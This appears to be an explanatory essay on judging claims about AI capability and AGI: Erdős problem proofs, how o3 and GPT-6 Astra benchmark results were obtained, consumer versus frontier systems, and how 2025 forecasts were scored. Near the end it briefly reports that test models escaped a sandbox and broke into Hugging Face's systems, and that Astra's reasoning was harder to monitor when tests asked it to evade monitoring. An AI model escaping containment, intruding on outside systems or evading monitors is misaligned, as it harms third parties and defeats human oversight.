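People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting an ability because somebody exaggerated it. After Weil's post, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet" (Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). That understates the search, in which the model had to recognise a theorem in unfamiliar vocabulary and, in one case, supplied a missing step. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting less clear.

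A false announcement is weak evidence about what a system can do, though it is good evidence that the announcer is careless. Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance that AI would solve an open Erdős problem within a year. Weil's post might have raised that to 90%. Bloom's correction should have brought it back to about 10% rather than to zero. A slightly lower estimate might also be reasonable, since OpenAI would surely have preferred to announce original solutions if GPT-5 had produced any.

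AI solved such a problem less than three months later. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, began giving batches of Erdős problems to publicly available models in December 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, saying it might be the first that AI had found on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

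By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the result demonstrated a "genuine increase in capability", but added that earlier work contained similar results proved by similar methods. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* also reports his warning that the problems differ enormously in difficulty. A problem that has stood for 50 years may have defeated many experts, or nobody may have seriously tried it.

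That caveat did not apply to OpenAI's next result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane, and conjectured a limit on how fast the number of such pairs can grow as points are added. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, using ideas from a distant branch of number theory.

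Timothy Gowers's assessments show how quickly the evidence changed. In November 2025 Gowers, a mathematician and Fields Medalist, wrote in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that language models saved time but were not yet likely to provide the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Six months later he wrote that if a human had submitted the unit-distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Each time he was describing the models then available, so the second statement does not show that the first was wrong.

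### A proof that a computer can check

Problem 728 shows how an announcement and a demonstration can coincide. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool made by Harmonic, to turn the solution into a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A simple, conventional program can check all the steps without relying on a language model's judgement, so it doesn't matter whether an AI wrote the proof. People with the file can run the check on their own computers.

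This is very different from asking a chatbot whether a proof is correct. Price gave each solution to a fresh chat, asked for a critique, and repeated the process until the solution seemed to hold. That improves the drafts but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked and no human has read.

Even when a proof passes a formal check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question. This can be difficult because Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and the contributors to Bloom's site had to reconstruct what he meant in problem 728. They also had to search for earlier solutions, because checking a proof's logic does not show whether the theorem is new. Tao noted that the model received some feedback after an initial attempt, so it had not worked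 entirely alone.

Researchers at Epoch AI have built *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark of unsolved conjectures written in Lean, so a computer can score any proof. Developers cannot leak the answers in advance because nobody has them. Earlier collections of unsolved problems had to leave out most of research mathematics because they were limited to problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find, such as constructing an object with certain properties.

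### Questions to ask about a claim

Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong between an announcement and a demonstration:

1. Which system did it, and can the public use that exact version?
2. Which task did it do, and who chose the task?
3. How many attempts did it make?
4. What did the attempts cost?
5. Who scored the result?
6. What counted as failure, and how many failures were there?
7. Who can repeat it or check it?

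In May 2026, a team of 21 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that its most capable agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems" for a few hundred dollars per problem. "Most capable" implies that the team compared several agents, so 9 is probably the highest of several counts. Of the roughly 650 open problems, these 353 were the ones that somebody had already written in formal logic. They may not be typical, so the 2.5% success rate may not apply to the rest.

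The total cost depends on what "per problem" means. If the agent spent $300 on each problem it tried, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. If the $300 figure covers only the nine solved problems, it leaves out most of the spending. The figure also does not show how many attempts the agent made at each problem within that budget.

The scoring is the strongest part of the claim, because a computer can check a proof of a formally stated problem. The announcement also includes enough information to work out that the agent left 344 problems unsolved. The word "open" needs the same care as in October 2025, because a problem marked as open may already have been solved. In January 2026, another team led by Google DeepMind examined 700 such problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

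Outsiders can check a formal proof without access to the agent, though they would need access to repeat the whole run. They also had independent evidence that AI could do this kind of work. Bloom was surprised that, until May, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models.

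## AGI claims about consumer products and about frontier systems

Barreto and Price solved an Erdős problem with a model that anyone could pay to use, but OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture with an unreleased one. People who say that AI has reached AGI, or is nowhere near it, may be thinking of either kind of system. The phrase "consumer-grade AGI" has no settled definition. It could mean a free chatbot that does most things as well as a person, an AGI that a household can afford, or the best model on sale.

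### What varies between the two kinds of claim

A consumer claim is about a system that the public can use, at the price and settings that the public gets. A frontier claim is about the best system a laboratory has, under the most favourable settings, whether or not anyone outside can use it. They can differ in five ways:

| | Consumer claim | Frontier claim |
|---|---|---|
| Release status | Anyone can use the system | The system may be unreleased, or open only to chosen testers |
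| Price tier | The customer's own plan, often a free one | The most expensive plan, or no plan at all |
| Computing power per task | The product's normal setting | As much as the developer will pay for |
| Tools and software | What comes with the product | Whatever raises the score |
| Subject area | Whatever the customer asks about | The subjects in which the model does best |

AGI claims about consumer products and about frontier systems are equally honest, but listeners can easily mistake one for the other when a company uses the same name for both systems. OpenAI, for example, used the name "o3" for two different models between December 2024 and April 2025.

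### The o3 preview and the o3 that people could buy

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. At first it accepted applications only from researchers who wanted to help with safety testing, as Willison noted while following the broadcast. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, had already tested this preview on 100 puzzles that it keeps mostly private. It tested the released model in April 2025. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025):

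| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 6 attempts per puzzle, about $26 | 75.7% |
| Preview | 1,024 attempts per puzzle, about $4,560 | 87.5% |
| Released | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released | Medium reasoning | 53% |

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize has revised them more than once, most recently in December 2025, using the prices of similar products, so other figures also circulate. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the preview cost about five times as much as a person did at its cheaper setting and about 900 times as much at its more expensive one. For the whole test, the more expensive setting cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle.

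The fall from 87.5% to 53% has several possible causes, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, that it could not use as much computing power per task, and that the company had tuned it for chat and other products. The released model also accepted images, which the preview did not. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles but had not directly trained the released model on them.

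At its "high" reasoning setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right. That is close to the preview's best score, but the puzzles it finished were probably the easier ones, and counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, o3 scored below 3% at both of its other settings. Chollet had expected a smart person to score over 95% on it without training.

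o3's FrontierMath score fell in a similar way. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, announced in December that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems, when other models solved less than 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch AI tested the released model on 18 April 2025 and got about 10%. Both the model and the test had changed. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the earlier version of the test had 180 problems and the later one had 290. OpenAI's December announcement had also included a second score of 10% or less, so Epoch AI's result was consistent with part of what the company had shown.

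Outsiders had little chance of working this out in December. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, while the public could see almost none of the problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, argues that readers who can't see the problems can't tell whether a higher score reflects deeper mathematics or a larger share of unexpectedly easy questions. The only remedy it suggests is to wait for the model's release and try it on a few problems.

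The frontier claim about o3 was true, since ARC Prize ran the test itself. A customer who expected to buy a model that scored 87.5% in April would have been disappointed, but the preview was a good guide to what customers would get later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer model, lists a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that costs would fall quickly. He had also written that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

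### Why free users and programmers disagree

In April 2026 Karpathy tried to explain on X why AI users had such different opinions of it. He described one group who had based their view on trying the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year. They shared videos of its voice mode giving silly answers, for example when asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash. A second group paid for the best coding agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had seen agents finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks, and took AI's abilities and risks much more seriously. Karpathy thought both groups were describing their own experience correctly.

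Price explains only part of the difference. Karpathy noted that even someone paying $200 a month might see little improvement in searches, advice or ordinary writing, because the largest gains were in technical subjects. He gave two reasons. The first, which Ord had also given in 2025, is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as it can with code but not with an essay. The second is that businesses pay well for programming, so AI companies assign more staff to improving it.

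Willison (2026) added, as an explanation for the videos, that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text chat. Many people would not guess this, since an AI that can hold a spoken conversation seems like it should be the smartest. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Models are sometimes wrong about themselves, but that date fits the period of GPT-4o.

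The two generations are far apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o 129 points and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, 156 points. This 27-point gap is larger than the one between the original GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025. Two people using the same app on the same day, one talking and one typing, could therefore be using models that differ more in capability than those two do.

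Karpathy's account is an impression from his own feed, not a survey, and it does not show that the second group is right about AGI. Professional users see the models doing the tasks they are best at, and may also misjudge the benefit, as the developers in METR's 2025 study did. *AGI is Here*, a forum essay from February 2026, shows the risk of generalizing from such use. It declared that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were AGI, partly because the writer, who works with the models every day, could delegate more work to them than he would expect of a junior engineer. One reader replied that he was using them mostly for programming, which they were best designed for, and that they were far less competent at other work.

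### Judging the frontier by a free product, and the reverse

A free product is poor evidence about frontier systems because a company that gives it to hundreds of millions of people has to keep it cheap to run. The car-wash video shows a real failure of the voice mode, but it doesn't show that no AI can handle such a question or that predictions about AI research are absurd. Free users could not have noticed the improvements in GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus* reported that they had never had access to Sol and that OpenAI had announced no plans to give them Astra.

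The opposite mistake is to advertise a product with a result its buyers can't get. Meta did this when it advertised Llama 4 with another version's score. A subtler case is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test with the product's safeguards off, but at launch the version on sale refused to write even a proof-of-concept attack, which security researchers use to show that a flaw is real. The score was a useful warning about what the model could do, but a security company that bought Astra because of it would have been misled.

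OpenAI disclosed in a note below its results that the scores are the highest at any level of effort, and that its research setup may give slightly different output from ChatGPT. Even so, its own staff had trouble separating claims about consumer products from claims about frontier systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several numbers had changed after publication. On one security test, the score for the older Sol model rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might reverse the change, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The error made Astra's lead look smaller, so marketing is an unlikely motive.

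Other changes made Astra look better by comparison. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose again, so for a time Astra's lead appeared to be about 20 points instead of 10. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections so users could compare models properly. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes were normal because settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revised a score.

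### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying customers. At a briefing for reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

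Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, pointed out that OpenAI was not formally calling the model AGI. In its launch post, OpenAI instead promised "a new generation of intelligence". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any more, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. A more generous reading is that OpenAI executives had to be careful with the word while Microsoft's rights depended on AGI, and by September Brockman could use it loosely. But no test result can count against a spiritual concept, so on either reading listeners learned how Brockman felt about Astra rather than what it could do.

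Journalists again had to supply a definition of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the one in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. A system could be generally smarter than humans in conversation and still not meet the charter's standard for work.

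OpenAI's evidence was mainly benchmark scores and demonstrations. These showed large improvements but did not establish that Astra met the charter's definition, since that would require comparing it with people across many jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. On one broad index of model ability in OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1, a competitor's model that was already out, scored 65.7. Anyone who called Astra AGI because of its general ability would have had to say the same of Fable 5.1. In Epoch AI's test of real work in November, an updated Astra still fell short of what the organisation expects of an employee.

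#### The ARC-AGI-3 result

The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which a player must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models that spring. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra.

That score depended on the harness, the software around a model that passes it each task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote down from one step to the next. In OpenAI's harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning.

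| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher in OpenAI's harness without any extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the whole test cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the point in its title, since Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness was still far above the score of any earlier model on sale. Whether to use the 99.9% from OpenAI's harness or the 62.7% from the standard one depends on the claim. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, while the result from OpenAI's harness supports a claim about a consumer product only if customers get the same memory features.

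ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement within the test, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human players were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for skill at puzzles. The requirement to acquire "any skill" is much harder to meet. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work, and ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

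#### Huang, Marcus and Forrester

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that Huang connected this with Astra's training on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The size of a training run is evidence of a model's cost rather than its abilities, and Huang's company sells the chips. He had already announced AGI earlier in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*), so if that claim was right, AGI did not arrive with Astra.

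Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". This objection is correct regardless of what Astra can do, so it doesn't show that Astra isn't AGI. The consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of unfairly changing his standard for AGI, because he had helped write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 but was now relying on a more demanding list of ten requirements from a bet.

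Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm had published in August 2025, which is better practice than choosing them after seeing the model. The criteria are that a system can learn by itself, build tools and collaborate. Forrester's analysts found that Astra clearly built tools, since it wrote its own software libraries while playing the ARC games. They thought it only just passed on learning, because it forgot everything after each run. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories because of the same weakness. Collaboration was the least developed of Astra's three abilities.

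The weak part of Forrester's argument is its standard for AGI. Its first stage of AGI requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call narrow AI. On Morris and colleagues' scale, such a system would count as general only if it performed well on most non-physical tasks.

| Who | Position on Astra | Definition | Evidence offered |
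|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | AGI, in his personal view | None; users can decide | Benchmarks and demonstrations |
| Huang | AGI | None | Number of Nvidia chips used in training |
| Forrester | "Barely competent" AGI | Three abilities, at a low level | ARC Prize's test and the firm's own assessment |
| ARC Prize | Not shown to be AGI | Any human skill, learned as efficiently | Its own test |

Musser reports that two pioneers of the term were also unconvinced. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. That falls short of a machine with new ideas, though doing valuable work faster than people is a good part of what AGI means under OpenAI's charter. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple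 question.

Investors hardly reacted to Huang's post. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported economists' view that real interest rates should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow and invest. Calm markets suggest investors did not expect such growth soon. The calm is weaker evidence about what Astra can do, since a very capable model might still spread slowly through the economy.

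### Should AGI mean the best system or one that people can buy?

One argument for judging AGI claims by the best system in existence is that AGI is supposed to be a level of ability, which a system can reach before it is sold, just as people could fly to the Moon in 1969 although no tickets were on sale. Some of AGI's most important effects could also come before any sale. A laboratory could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and a model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous even if only its developer has it. Prices also fall, so customers often later get abilities that one laboratory first achieved at great expense, as happened with o3.

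A rule that counts only products would also have odd results. If a company built a system that could do almost any job but held it back because it was unsafe, AGI would not exist under this rule until the company released it. A price limit would also let a price cut change whether a system qualifies, even if the model stayed the same. LEAP's definition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. The o3 preview cost $26 a puzzle, compared with $5 for a person, so a price cut of about 4% would have brought it within that limit.

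The main argument for requiring a product is that anyone can test a model on sale, repeat the test and find its failures, whereas the public must take a company's word for an unreleased one. A price limit also matters, because without one "can do the task" is very easy to satisfy. *AGI is Here* expressed confidence that the models of February 2026, with a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics, could make a peanut butter sandwich, "though perhaps at the cost of millions of tokens". A token is a word or part of one. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, a sandwich that took five million would cost $250. Such a machine would be an achievement in robotics, but it would be too expensive to replace café workers.

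Most of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the claim is clear. Someone warning about dangerous abilities, or about AI that automates AI research, should judge the best system in existence, because a system can be dangerous before it is for sale. Someone predicting effects on jobs, or asking customers to pay, should judge what people can buy at the price they would pay. An executive who says only that "AGI is here" gets the alarm and investment that follow a claim about frontier systems, and the sales that follow a claim about products, without having to support either claim.

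### The gap between internal and public models in late 2026

As of December 2026, the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, but outsiders have only rough ways to estimate how much stronger. One way is to measure the delay between the first news of a model and its release. For o3 this was 117 days. For Astra it was at least 27 days, counting from 7 August, when Axios reported that OpenAI was holding the model back for more safety tests. A company has a working model before anyone outside hears of it, so these figures are minimums.

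Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year on its index. At that rate, delays of 27 and 117 days correspond to about 1 and 4.5 points. GPT-5 led o3 by 3 points. The real gap may be larger, because progress seems to have been faster in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best publicly available closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. It could measure that gap because outsiders can test both kinds of model. Its database also lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but without an index score.

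Consumers get frontier models late, and companies can also withhold some of a model's abilities when they release it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Constantin reported that both versions released in September blocked the most advanced of these abilities. For most office work, customers therefore got something close to the model OpenAI had tested, but its computer security abilities were much more limited.

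Outsiders sometimes learn about internal models by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for experiments, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public had not learned from any launch post or benchmark that OpenAI had models able to do this.

Official checks before release are also limited. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but Constantin noted that the review was voluntary and was not an approval. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Independent testers can see more if a company gives them access, but the company may limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in October 2026.

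Even good access to a model may become less useful. One way to find out what a model is doing is to read its written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected such monitoring to keep getting harder.

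## How the expectations of 2025 compare with what happened

By December 2026, many forecasts from 2025 could be checked against what had happened. AI test scores and revenue had exceeded most forecasts, while public concern and the effects on jobs had grown much less than some people expected.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a question with a deadline, an agreed way to settle the answer, and a number from the forecaster. For a yes-or-no question, the number is a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability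 they believe.

Forecasters can answer a question about a quantity with a median and a range. If they judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of their 80% ranges should contain the true value. Ranges can reveal overconfidence even before anyone knows the answer. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. If half the readers give ranges entirely above some number and the other half give ranges entirely below it, at least half the ranges must be wrong, even though every reader claimed a 90% chance of being right.

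In January 2025, Altman said that agents may "join the workforce" that year. The prediction had a deadline, but it can't be scored because nobody had agreed what would count as joining, and "may" could mean 20% or 80%. If agents did not join, a 20% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 and an 80% forecast would get 0.64, where lower is better.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, surveyed 421 people on where they expected AI to be at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions. Most respondents found the survey through X or the AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that high-level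 machine intelligence would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
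| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right on the whole. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where AI improved nearly twice as much in log-odds as the median respondent expected. The organisers caused part of that error by giving 35% as the best score so far, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

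The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combines forecasts from two groups that missed in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3, with a score of about 24%, while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast below that score, and those who answered afterwards forecast somewhat too high.

Respondents underestimated annualised revenue, a company's current rate of income scaled up to a full year, by nearly half. The $4.7 billion starting figure they were given used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, still more than a quarter below the result. Respondents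 were also overconfident about revenue, as only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

Some forecasters expected job losses and fears about safety to make AI a leading political worry in 2025, but the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem rose by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for computer security, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The organisers eventually settled all three as "yes". The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But in May 2025 the organisers had expected to leave the weapons question unsettled, because OpenAI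 had changed its rating system. Without that question the average is 0.14, which is fairly good. With so few questions, the average depends heavily on how the organisers settled one of them.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is little help in choosing between their dates for AGI. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about whether such scores lead to machines that can do every job.

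### LEAP, AI Impacts and the proofs of 2026

The larger expert surveys were less accurate than the AI Digest's self-selected enthusiasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the surveys' forecasts with later results, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published others from its LEAP panel.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
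|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (LEAP experts, 2025) | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (LEAP experts, late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (AI Impacts, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

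LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The panel answered in November and December 2025, and according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, a level the median expert had expected five years later. Todd gives an even higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. A reader's comment under the institute's post urges caution about the 33% because GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 hard problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that interval is above the median expert's forecast for 2026, but far below the forecast for 2030.

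The time-horizon forecast became outdated almost as quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters gave a median forecast of 3.5 hours for the end of the year, and the public gave 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from then on, the slow long-run rate, it would pass six hours, Todd's forecast, by the end of December.

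The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The respondents may have considered 2026 possible even though their median date was 2054, and people who give wide ranges will sometimes see an early result. LEAP's experts were closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. But Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027, which earned him a Brier score of 0.86. He thought that finding a new idea might be much harder for AI than answering difficult questions with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head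 of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Amodei on code

Lab leaders seldom make forecasts specific enough to check, but Amodei came close in March 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The first prediction has a number and a deadline, September 2025 at the latest, but it is unclear whose code he meant.

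If he meant all programmers, the prediction almost certainly failed. Nobody measures AI's share of the world's new code, but use of Anthropic's coding agent grew more than tenfold in the three months to September 2025, according to a company announcement quoted in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Growth that fast would have been hard if AI had already been writing nearly all code. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026), an anonymous and hostile scorecard, complains that the prediction quietly became one about code "at Anthropic" after the deadline passed.

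Amodei's prediction did eventually come true at Anthropic. The company stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported the following month in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. That was a year after the latest date Amodei had given, although Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier. Its staff build the tool, use it before anyone else and have strong reasons to use it heavily, so the figure is a poor guide to how much programmers elsewhere rely on AI.

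Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job, so AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the day writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that without using any of the engineer's time. The engineer saves 27% of the day and works about 1.4 times as fast, not ten times. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code in an Anthropic staff survey reported a median speed-up of only 1.25 times. By April 2026, the average in another staff survey was 4 times. Both figures are self-reports of the kind that proved wrong in METR's trial.

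### Altman on agents, and the dates still open

Whether Altman's prediction about agents came true depends on what it means to "join the workforce". Companies paid for agents and gave them real tasks in 2025, mainly in programming, and Claude Code alone was earning more than $500 million a year by September. But agents did not do a job as an employee does. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general assistants, which book travel or order food, struggled to attract users that year.

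Altman also expected agents to "materially change the output of companies". That probably happened at some software firms, but no broad economic figure for 2025 shows it. Supporters and critics can honestly disagree about whether he was right. If he had predicted that a tenth of large companies would replace at least one full-time position with an agent by December 2025, everyone could have looked for the same evidence.

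Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. He was wrong, unless intelligence means only what short tests measure, because the models available that December were still worse than almost everyone at running longer projects.

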